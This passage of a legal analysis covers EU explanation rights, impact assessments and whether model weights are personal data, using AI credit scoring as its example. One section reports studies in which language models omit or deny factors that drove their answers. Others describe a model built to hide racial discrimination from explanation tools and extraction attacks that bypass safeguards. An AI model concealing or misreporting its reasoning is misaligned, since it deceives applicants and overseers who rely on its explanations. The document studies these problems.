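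Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a dishonest company could exploit these weaknesses. Both methods probe a model with artificial inputs, many of which do not resemble data about real people. The researchers built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but detected the artificial inputs and used harmless factors for those, so the explanations pointed to the harmless factors.

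The Austrian authority's order to explain how much each item mattered therefore has no single correct answer for a complex model. A controller can still give an honest answer if it names its method and the group it compares the applicant with. The controller can also avoid much of the difficulty by using a model simple enough to read directly. Cynthia Rudin has argued for this since 2019, saying that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on structured data such as credit records. But even for the lender's two-input formula, the main reason for refusal depended on the choice of average.

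### Language models that give reasons

A language model's fluent explanation of a score does not necessarily solve the problem, because an explanation written after the score cannot have influenced it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps do influence the answer. But other things in the prompt can also influence the answer without appearing in the steps.

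In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that changed its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is faithful.

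An experiment on hiring is closer to the decisions that Article 22 covers. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had several models screen CVs that differed only in details that suggested the candidate's race or sex. When they added realistic context, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models tended to favour Black over white candidates and women over men. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this, so a rejected candidate who received it as an explanation would not have known there was anything to contest.

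Asking the model directly may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, William Walden (2026) repeated the hint experiment and asked models to report any unusual content in the prompt and whether they had used it. The models often denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed them to use hints.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in schools, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the method it had used.

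There is also evidence that written reasoning can be informative. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Working out a household's debts from forty pages of bank statements might be such a task, but an applicant's name could bias a model's decision without any written steps. The models tested in 2025 are also several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

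The Court asked for the principles "actually applied", and a model's account of its own reasoning does not meet that standard unless someone has checked it. People, including loan officers, also give reasons that did not drive their decisions, but the right in Article 15(1)(h) exists because no officer took part in the decision. The omissions also matter legally, since an applicant would need to know whether race, sex or another protected characteristic influenced the decision.

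A vendor can get better evidence by testing the model. Suppose a language model gives an applicant 41 out of 100 and the bank requires 60. The vendor could run the same application 50 times to see how much the score varies by chance, then 50 more times with one missed payment removed. If the typical score rises from 41 to 63, the vendor can tell the applicant that the missed payment made the difference, whatever the model wrote about it. The vendor could test the influence of a name or postcode in the same way.

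Such tests show only the effects of the changes the vendor thought to try. Slight rewording can also change a language model's score, so the result may depend on how the vendor describes the altered facts. A vendor that cannot produce a reliable explanation even with testing should not use the model for decisions that Article 22 covers.

### Who holds the information

The duty to explain falls on the controller, but the controller may have bought the model and know little about it. If a bank buys a score from a vendor that uses a developer's language model, the bank knows its own threshold and what the applicant wrote on the form, but the vendor holds the prompt and any data it added.

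The bank needs to secure access to the rest when it signs the contract, because it normally has only a month to answer an applicant. It could ask the vendor for:

- a full list of the personal data that go into each score
- the main reasons for each score, with the method used to find them
- the ability to rerun an application with altered facts, on the version of the model that produced the original score
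- help with requests within a fixed time, such as ten working days
- a promise to submit confidential material to an authority or court that asks for it

The vendor would need matching terms from the developer, particularly continued access to old versions. Where the developer hosts the model and acts as a processor, the GDPR already requires a contract that obliges the developer to help the controller respond to people's requests, as far as possible. This obligation is much weaker than a duty to explain a score itself.

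A developer may still refuse to hand over the weights, the training data or the results of its internal tests. It may also withhold the model's full written reasoning. OpenAI has done so since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and has shown customers summaries instead. The weights would be of little use to the applicant, but the full reasoning could help a vendor find errors, such as a misread income figure.

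The Court's procedure for trade secrets works less well here, because the controller can only submit information that it has. D&B could have shown the authority its own formula, but a bank cannot submit a developer's training records. The authority can demand information from controllers and processors, which includes a developer that processes the applicant's data on its own servers, but not obviously one that only supplied the model as a file. In that case the vendor at least has the weights and can test the model as much as it likes.

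### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also contains a right to an explanation. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission then proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The Research Institute's *Das Recht auf Erklärung im AI Act* (2025) explains the right to Austrian consumers and the groups that represent them. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the act, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

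The most important difference is that Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer really weighs a score against the rest of the application, the refusal may fall outside Article 22 and so outside the GDPR's right to an explanation. The applicant could still ask the bank under Article 86 what part the score played. This would help many of the people companies have kept outside Article 22 by adding a human reviewer.

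In other respects the right is narrower. It applies only to AI systems, and only to the listed uses. The phone company's decision about CK would qualify as a listed use only because it relied on an assessment of her creditworthiness. If the invented lender's staff had chosen the numbers in its formula by hand, the formula would probably not count as an AI system, because the act's preamble excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so an applicant whom software has refused without human involvement would normally rely on the GDPR.

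It is not yet clear how much detail Article 86 requires. "The main elements of the decision taken" suggests that the bank must give reasons for the particular refusal, including what the loan officer considered. To explain the system's "role", the bank might only have to say that it used a score and how much weight it gave the score, not how the vendor calculated it. The CJEU could read this right and the GDPR's in the same way, since both help people contest decisions, but the wording of Article 86 is about the decision and the GDPR's is about the logic of the processing.

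Neither right gives the applicant a claim against the developer as such. The deployer has to answer under Article 86, as the controller does under the GDPR. The act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that help deployers interpret its output. A bank could use them to explain what a score of 41 means in general, but it would still need the vendor's help to find out why this applicant got 41.

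## Risk assessments and design duties along the supply chain

An applicant can demand an explanation only after a decision, but the duties to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and to design for data protection apply earlier. Both fall on the controller, so the bank in the loan example has to assess a model that another company trained.

### How a DPIA works

The controller first works out whether it needs a DPIA. Systematic scoring like the bank's always requires one. For less obvious cases, 2017 guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators list nine warning signs, such as scoring people, combining datasets, using new technology and controlling who gets a contract. Processing that shows two of these signs usually requires a DPIA.

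In the bank's DPIA, the four parts that Article 35(7) requires would cover:

- what the processing involves and what it is for, including the data on the application form, the data the vendor adds, and what happens to people below the threshold
- whether the processing is necessary and proportionate (if income and debts predict repayment almost as well, the bank would struggle to justify giving the model a year of card payments)
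- the risks to data subjects, such as a wrong refusal, discrimination or a leak of financial records
- the measures that address those risks, which might include human review of refusals, regular tests and a limit on how long the vendor keeps the data

The bank must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate ask applicants or their representatives for their views. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes.

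The controller itself judges how much risk remains after its safeguards. If it thinks the risk is still high, it must send the DPIA to the supervisory authority under Article 36 and wait up to fourteen weeks for written advice, or longer if the authority asks for more information. A bank that wants to launch its product next month therefore has reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough. Nobody outside the bank checks this conclusion unless the authority asks to see the DPIA.

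An authority that finds a DPIA inadequate can order the controller to improve it, suspend the processing or impose a fine. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a June 2025 case against Ireland's Department of Social Protection, which had used facial matching on people who applied for a public services card. The department's DPIA lacked required details about necessity, proportionality and risk. The DPC fined the department €550,000 and gave it nine months to find a valid legal ground or stop processing the biometric data. The department has appealed. That sum also covered more serious breaches, including processing the data without a legal ground, so it is hard to tell how large the fine for a poor DPIA alone would have been.

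A British case is closer to the bank's situation because the company had not trained the model it used. In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to its Snapchat app. That October the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's version of the GDPR, provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. It warned that Snap might have to stop offering the chatbot in Britain. In response, Snap produced a fuller DPIA, and the regulator closed the case in 2024 without a fine. The regulator never set a limit on how often the chatbot could give a child bad advice.

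### What the bank can find out about the model

The bank knows how it uses the score but knows much less about how the score works. For example, it can easily compare refusal rates by age because it has applicants' dates of birth, but counting wrong refusals is much harder because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a bank lends to 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and refuses 1,500 men and 1,500 women. Among the people who get loans, 4% of each sex default, so the score appears to work equally well for both. But if 60% of the refused women and only 40% of the refused men would have repaid, the bank has wrongly refused 900 women and 600 men, and its records don't show it. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of people below the threshold, which would be expensive. A credit agency might also be able to tell the bank how refused applicants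 fared with other lenders.

Small groups also make default rates harder to estimate. If the bank has lent to 200 self-employed people and 10 have defaulted, the default rate is 5%, but the true risk could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. A vendor with results from 10,000 similar borrowers at many banks could narrow that range to about 4.6% to 5.4%. For some groups the bank has no figures at all. It usually does not know applicants' ethnic origin and would need a specific legal ground to collect this sensitive information, even to check for discrimination.

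The bank has even less access to the training data. A vendor that built its own scoring model can say whose repayment records it used, but if the score comes from a general language model, the developer may offer only a broad description such as "publicly available web pages". That would not tell the bank whether the model has learned to associate certain neighbourhoods with unpaid debts.

The bank can look for some failures itself by submitting test applications with missing payslips, foreign names or irregular incomes. But the developer may have run thousands of tests and received error reports from many customers. If the developer hosts and updates the model, the bank's DPIA can also go out of date without the bank knowing.

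### The missing duty for makers of technology

Article 25 of the GDPR binds only the controller, whose measures may depend on the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. The obvious solution would be to require the company that makes a product to design it safely, but Recital 78 merely encourages producers to do so.

A complaint described in the same annual report from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) shows how a supplier can stay outside these duties. A person alleged a data breach on a website that Patreon hosted. The DPC found that Patreon was not the controller for the site's processing, because it neither ran the site nor decided why and how the site used personal data. A developer could similarly argue that it is not the controller when a bank uses its model to process personal data.

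A developer that trains a model on personal data may need to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The assessment concerns the people in the training data and is normally finished before the developer knows who will use the model. It might cover the risk that the model repeats someone's home address, but it is unlikely to cover the risk that the model underrates self-employed loan applicants. A bank that uses the model to assess loan applications has to consider that second risk but has little of the relevant information.

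The 2017 guidelines suggest a partial remedy. They say that a DPIA can be useful for a product that many controllers will use, and that each controller can draw on the maker's assessment when writing its own. This would work well for a credit scoring product, because the vendor knows roughly how customers will use it. It is harder for a general model, which might be used to score loans, translate letters and write software. The guidelines do not require the maker to produce an assessment in either case.

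### Passing the duty upstream

Defenders of the current arrangement can answer that the duty reaches makers through purchasing. The bank risks a fine if it uses a model without assessing it, so it should demand test results from the vendor, and the vendor should demand them from the developer. A developer that refuses will lose sales to one that agrees. Recital 78 says that public tenders should take data protection by design into account. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on Article 25 go further and tell controllers not to choose suppliers whose systems would keep them from complying.

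If the developer or vendor acts as the bank's processor, Article 28 requires the bank to check that it offers sufficient guarantees, and the contract must oblige the processor to assist with the DPIA. How much the processor must assist depends on the nature of the processing and the information it has. A developer that supplies a model as a file does not have this duty. There is also a proposal to extend Article 25 to processors.

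Large buyers can press suppliers to change their products. SURF, which negotiates software contracts for Dutch universities and colleges, advised its members in December 2024 not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, after a DPIA found high privacy risks. One concern was that Copilot's answers could contain inaccurate personal data. Microsoft made changes, and in September 2025 SURF softened its advice and told members to use the product with caution.

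Few deployers have that much influence. A savings bank with 4,000 loan applications a year is a negligible customer for a large developer, which will probably offer it the standard contract or nothing. If the bank buys its scores from a vendor, it may have no contract with the developer, and the vendor may be just as small a customer.

Small banks could negotiate together through a trade association, or choose a vendor that uses a downloadable model and can test it freely. Legally, a bank that cannot get enough information to assess a model should do without it. But if its competitors use the same model, it may prefer to write a vague DPIA and hope nobody asks to see it. At a conference covered in the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR remains 'fundamental' to AI regulation*, Deirdre Kilroy said organisations sometimes do DPIAs "almost as a matter of rote". She warned that a regulator will look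 for the DPIA when something goes wrong.

The purchasing argument is therefore fairly convincing for governments and large banks, but weak for the many small organisations that buy AI products on standard terms. Large buyers may also help small ones, because a developer that has written documentation for SURF can give it to everyone else at little extra cost. This helps only where their uses are similar, since documentation about an office assistant will not help a savings bank assess a credit score.

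### Irish supervision of developers

Authorities can act on a developer directly, rather than through its customers' purchasing decisions, when the developer is itself a controller, as it usually is when it trains a model on its own users' data. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads on their cross-border cases. It has used data protection impact assessments mainly to influence products before launch.

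The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss planned products with the regulator before they begin processing data. The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way from 2021 to 2025. A summary of the report (Data Protection Commission, 2026) names Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies. The products included language models, facial recognition and agents.

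Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers by May 2026, and that generative AI made up 79% of that share. The law firm Arthur Cox counts 498 supervisory engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, on AI and other subjects.

Transparency was the most common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies thought they had good reasons to say little. A company that uses AI to detect fraud, for instance, may worry that criminals will evade the system if they learn how it works. The DPC answered that companies must inform people before the processing starts and cannot fix a failure to do so by informing them later. The other main concern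 was whether developers could rely on legitimate interest as their legal ground for training.

The DPC made recommendations in most cases, and some companies changed their products or plans:

- In 2024 its interventions led to pauses in model training and to opt-outs from an AI system that evaluated voices, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025).
- It reviewed OpenAI's DPIA before ChatGPT Agent launched in the EU. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* also describes changes by Meta and LinkedIn, though the DPC did not declare either company compliant.
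- Etsy changed a chatbot after early discussions with the DPC, as Arthur Cox notes.
- Several companies had planned to train models on data that AI agents extracted from users' private messages. In the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, the regulator announced that they had agreed not to.

The last example is the most impressive, because people who write to someone who uses an AI agent probably do not know the agent can read their messages. The DPC told the companies that such training would breach the GDPR, and obtained commitments from them within weeks. A formal inquiry would have taken much longer, and the training might have finished before it ended.

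The weakness of this approach is that it produces little public law. Most public information about these discussions comes from the regulator, which has an interest in showing that they work. A developer outside the process can read the DPC's general recommendations but not the DPIAs that satisfied it. Companies can also stop cooperating. X gave the DPC a DPIA for its Grok chatbot, but the regulator still went to court in 2024 over X's use of Europeans' posts for training. According to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, this was the first time the DPC had used its power to seek an injunction.

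### The PaLM 2 inquiry

A formal inquiry into Google could clarify when developers need a DPIA. On 12 September 2024, the DPC began to investigate whether Google had carried out any legally required DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, the language model that preceded Gemini (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Law Society Gazette's *DPC begins probe into Google AI system* reports that the inquiry was part of a wider effort by EU regulators to deal with the use of personal data in AI development. Google told Fortune (2024) that it took its obligations seriously and would work constructively with the regulator.

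The DPC had announced no decision by early December 2026, and the annual report did not list the inquiry among the large cross-border cases that reached a key stage in 2025. The DPC fined Google €403 million in September 2026, but that fine was for Google's use of location data and followed an investigation that began in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026).

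A decision would matter to other developers even though Google has long since replaced PaLM 2. The DPC's announcement referred to obligations that Google "may have had", so it left open whether training a general model requires a DPIA. There is a good case that it does, because training on data from millions of people is large in scale and uses new technology, two of the warning signs in the 2017 guidelines. But a duty to assess risks before training loses much of its value if the regulator needs more than two years to say whether the duty applied.

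### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places duties directly on the provider of a high-risk system, which in the loan example is the vendor. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, and the measures used to test it
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
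- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
- where appropriate, relevant information about the training and test data
- the arrangements for human oversight

Much of this is information the bank could not find out for itself. Article 26(9) connects the two laws by requiring deployers to use these instructions in their DPIAs. A savings bank would no longer need bargaining power to get basic test results. However, the words "where appropriate" leave the vendor some discretion, and average accuracy across all customers may not reliably predict accuracy for one bank's applicants.

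Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses high-risk AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank is therefore covered, but most private employers that screen job applications are not. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what specific risks they face, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must send the results to the authority that supervises compliance with the AI Act. If a DPIA already covers some of these points, the new assessment only has to cover the rest.

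The two assessments should overlap, since a DPIA should also consider rights such as equal treatment. DPIAs often do not, according to guidance that Alessandro Mantelero prepared for researchers who apply for EU funding. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains the method the guidance recommends. The assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and severe the harm is, and does not average the ratings. A bank therefore could not offset a high risk of discrimination with excellent data security. The guidance is not official and was not written for banks, but they could use the same method.

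The act requires less of the developer of a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, these developers have had to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build products on them, though many open-source models are exempt. The documentation helps the vendor write its instructions. But the developer does not have to test the model for credit scoring, so the vendor has to do that.

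The rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed. Articles 13, 26 and 27 were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, six days before the original deadline. Until December 2027, the bank must carry out a DPIA without any right under the AI Act to the vendor's instructions. Even after that, the act will generally apply to a scoring system already on the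 market only if its design changes significantly.

### What a DPIA can require of a model

A bank cannot assess the risk of wrong refusals without knowing roughly how often they happen. Article 35 therefore in effect requires the bank to test the score or get test results from someone else. If the results are bad, the bank has to take measures, and an authority can stop the processing if it does not. The same applies to a developer that trains on personal data. It might have to test whether the model outputs people's addresses or false claims that they committed crimes, and then filter the training data or the model's answers.

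Article 35 of the GDPR does not set a standard that the model must meet. Suppose tests show that a bank using a vendor's credit score wrongly refuses loans to 5% of the men who would have repaid and 8% of the women who would have. The bank could ask the vendor to correct the score, send doubtful cases to a loan officer, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The difference may be illegal under discrimination law, and an authority may disagree with the bank's judgement, but the GDPR does not set a maximum gap.

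The law also limits whose interests a DPIA must consider. The general test for needing one refers to risks to "natural persons", but the required contents refer to risks to data subjects. If a criminal uses a language model to write malware, the victims may have no connection to the developer's training data. A developer could include such dangers in its DPIA, but an authority would find it hard to penalise a developer that left them out.

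The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their DPIAs, although the 2017 guidelines encourage them to release at least a summary. Controllers do not have to send DPIAs to the data protection authority unless it asks or Article 36 applies. California, by contrast, will require businesses to certify to its privacy regulator that they have done their risk assessments. An applicant refused by a bank can ask for the logic of the score under Article 15, but has no similar right to see the tests the bank relied on when it decided to use the score.

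## Whether a trained model is personal data and its developer a controller

A developer's duties under the GDPR usually begin with training. Whether they continue afterwards depends mainly on whether the finished model still contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

### Who is the controller at each stage

The company that decides to train a model and chooses the data is the controller for the training. When the Higher Regional Court of Cologne examined Meta's training plans in 2025, Meta did not deny that it would use personal data, and the court treated it as the controller. An organisation that collects web pages for its own purposes and lets developers use them is a separate controller for the collection. A vendor that later fine-tunes the model, by training it further on a smaller dataset such as its own repayment records, is the controller for that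 training.

After training, the developer holds a file of numbers, the model's weights, which it can keep on its own servers or publish for anyone to download. Storing and publishing are forms of processing, but the GDPR covers them only if the file contains personal data. If it does, the developer is the controller for its copy, and a vendor that downloads the weights becomes the controller for its own copy. Otherwise, nobody is a controller at this stage.

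When the model runs, the controller is whoever decides to use it on people's data. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is therefore a controller. When it hosts the model for a business, it is usually only a processor, as in the loan example, but the developer and the business could also be joint or separate controllers. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by a German state regulator, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, advises businesses to clarify this before they start. A business that runs downloaded weights on its own computers is the sole controller.

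| Stage | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data and training | Developer | Developer |
| Holding and distributing the model, if it contains personal data | Developer | Developer for its copy and for publishing it, and each company that downloads the weights for its own copy |
| Holding and distributing the model, if it contains none | Nobody | Nobody |
| Running the model | Business customer, or the developer for its own chatbot | Company that runs the model |

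### The Hamburg thesis

In its 2024 paper, the Hamburg authority argued that a language model stores no personal data. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each token with a number. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context, and its file has no entry for Mia Müller. It learns that "ller" often comes after "Mü", but "Mü" can also begin "Mühe", the German word for effort.

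The Court of Justice has classed IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person or to something that person owns. The Hamburg authority thought neither a token nor the statistical links between tokens do this. It concluded that storing a model is not processing, so people can demand access, correction or erasure only for an AI system's inputs and outputs. It also concluded that a company may use a model even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view of models in 2023, comparing them to statistical reports.

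Under the Court's case law, information is not personal data if identifying the person would require illegal means or a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information also relied on this test, noting that extracting training text usually takes a deliberate attack by experts, which may be a crime under German law. The attackers also need the training data to tell real text from invented text, and developers rarely publish that data.

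The authority no longer seems to hold this view. According to CR-online, a German blog on technology law, the commissioner abandoned it in May 2025 at the Cologne court's hearing on Meta. But no court appears to have decided the question under the GDPR, so the arguments still matter.

### When the EDPB considers a model anonymous

In September 2024 Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB for a common position, because the national authorities did not have one. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should examine each model separately.

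A model whose purpose is to produce personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it, cannot be anonymous. For other models, an authority has to consider whether someone could extract data about the people in the training set directly from the weights, or obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. The model is anonymous only if the likelihood of each is "insignificant" for every one of those people, considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

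The test is strict because it applies to every person. A model that has memorised the addresses of 50 people fails it even if the data of 500 million others is safe. An authority may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

The controller has to prove that its model is anonymous. The EDPB lists evidence that authorities could look at:

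- how the developer chose its sources and removed personal data from them
- whether it used training methods that limit what a model can learn about one person
- the amount of training data compared with the number of weights
- tests against known attacks, although these show only that the model resists those attacks

Filters that block personal data in a model's answers also help against extraction through queries, but not against someone who has the weights. A developer that cannot support its claim that a model is anonymous may have breached the GDPR's accountability rule, even if the model contains no personal data.

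The EDPB has the better answer to the argument about tokens. It points out that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, if software can recover it. An ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, one for each letter, none of which identifies anyone on its own. Responding to a similar point about encryption, the Hamburg authority had said that no key restores all of a model's training data. That is true, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, and the weights take up about 140 gigabytes. But the GDPR protects one person's address even if nothing else can be recovered from the model.

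The argument about effort is stronger, because it depends on how much someone can actually get out of a model and at what cost.

### What researchers have extracted from models

A model that has learned to predict text well can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data exactly, because at each step the passage's next token is also the most likely one. Researchers call this memorisation. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that memorisation can make a model personal data, and notes that larger models memorise more personal data, though imperfectly.

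Models memorise some texts far more than others. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would reproduce the next 50 exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

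Hosted models can reproduce books too. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, without the researchers bypassing either model's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% before refusing to continue.

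These experiments make it hard to argue that weights contain only general patterns of language. They are weaker evidence that weights contain personal data, because copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, while most people's addresses appear there once or twice, if at all. The best-known experiment on personal data is from 2023, when Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, which eventually made it output training text. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. The Hamburg authority objected that the reported cost of $200 covered only the queries, and that the researchers had also needed expertise and nine terabytes of text for comparison. It added that developers usually respond to such attacks by improving their safeguards.

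Newer results suggest that developers can greatly reduce the risk. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's researchers prompted their models with 50-token extracts from the training data and found no personal information in the text that the models had memorised. Google also released VaultGemma in 2025, a small model trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no single piece of training text has much effect on the model. Tests detected no memorisation, but VaultGemma performed only about as well as models from five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee also applies to each piece of text rather than each person, so someone whose address appears in 500 documents gets much less protection than someone whose address appears in one.

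### How effort changes the likelihood

Whether a likelihood is insignificant depends on how often someone tries. If a model produces a certain passage with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the probability of getting the output at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The table shows how quickly a rare output becomes likely with repeated attempts.

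| Probability per query | After 100 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 | almost 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

At $1 per million tokens, 100 queries of 100 tokens each cost one cent, and 10,000 such queries cost a dollar. A test that tries each passage only once can therefore miss text that someone would get for very little money by repeating the query.

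A passage with a probability of 0.01 may still be hard to obtain. Someone who asks for Mia Müller's address 100 times may get one right answer and 99 wrong ones, and be unable to tell which is right. The Hamburg authority was right that checking can be the hard part, but the difficulty depends on the information. A person can test a phone number by calling it. An answer that comes up in 40 of 100 attempts stands out without any checking. A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. A model that picked birthdays at random would get the day and month right about once in 365 attempts, but it would practically never guess a ten-digit phone number.

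Holding the weights makes an attack easier. A company that hosts a model can limit the number of queries, watch for suspicious ones and filter the answers. Someone who has downloaded the model can make as many attempts as their computers allow and remove any filter that is separate from the weights. If they already know a passage, they can calculate directly how likely the model is to produce it, as Cooper and colleagues did. So a large model trained on web pages is less likely to pass the EDPB's test if its weights are public.

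By contrast, a lender's scoring formula with two inputs and three fixed numbers, fitted to thousands of borrowers, is almost certainly anonymous, because it is too small to store any borrower's repayment history.

### The same data in different hands

The Court of Justice has since ruled that data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case arose after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to identify who wrote them.

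According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had passed to Deloitte. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who wrote them, the comments might not be personal data in its hands. But they were personal data for the SRB, which had to tell people about the transfer beforehand. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as confirming that the concept of personal data is relative.

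For models, this could split responsibility between a developer and its customers. The developer can use its training data to check whether an output is genuine, but a vendor that has downloaded the weights usually cannot. The weights might then be personal data for the developer but not for the vendor, in which case part of the Hamburg argument would still hold for companies that use other companies' models.

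Deloitte needed extra information to connect a comment with its author, but text from the web often includes people's names. If a model completes a sentence about Mia Müller with her real address, the output identifies her to anyone who reads it. The ruling is therefore more helpful to companies that use a model whose developer removed the names before training.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, suggests another test. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that would identify someone. A bank's system that sends the model loan applications and accepts only a number between 0 and 100 will hardly ever reveal a stranger's address, whereas a public chatbot might. This test seems sensible, but the bank would also have to keep the weights from anyone who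 could use them differently, since the EDPB takes unintended reuse and disclosure into account.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on national governments' negotiations, proposes requiring the EDPB to explain when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

### What copyright courts have found in the weights

Courts have examined whether a model's weights can contain training text, but in copyright cases. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains that the court considered the song lyrics physically fixed in OpenAI's models because the models could reproduce them.

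The same court reached a similar conclusion on 31 July 2026 about Suno, an AI music company. Suno argued that its weights contain only mathematical patterns and that GEMA had caused the similarities by using very narrow prompts. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court rejected both arguments because the matches were too long and complex to be coincidence. Neither judgment is final, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

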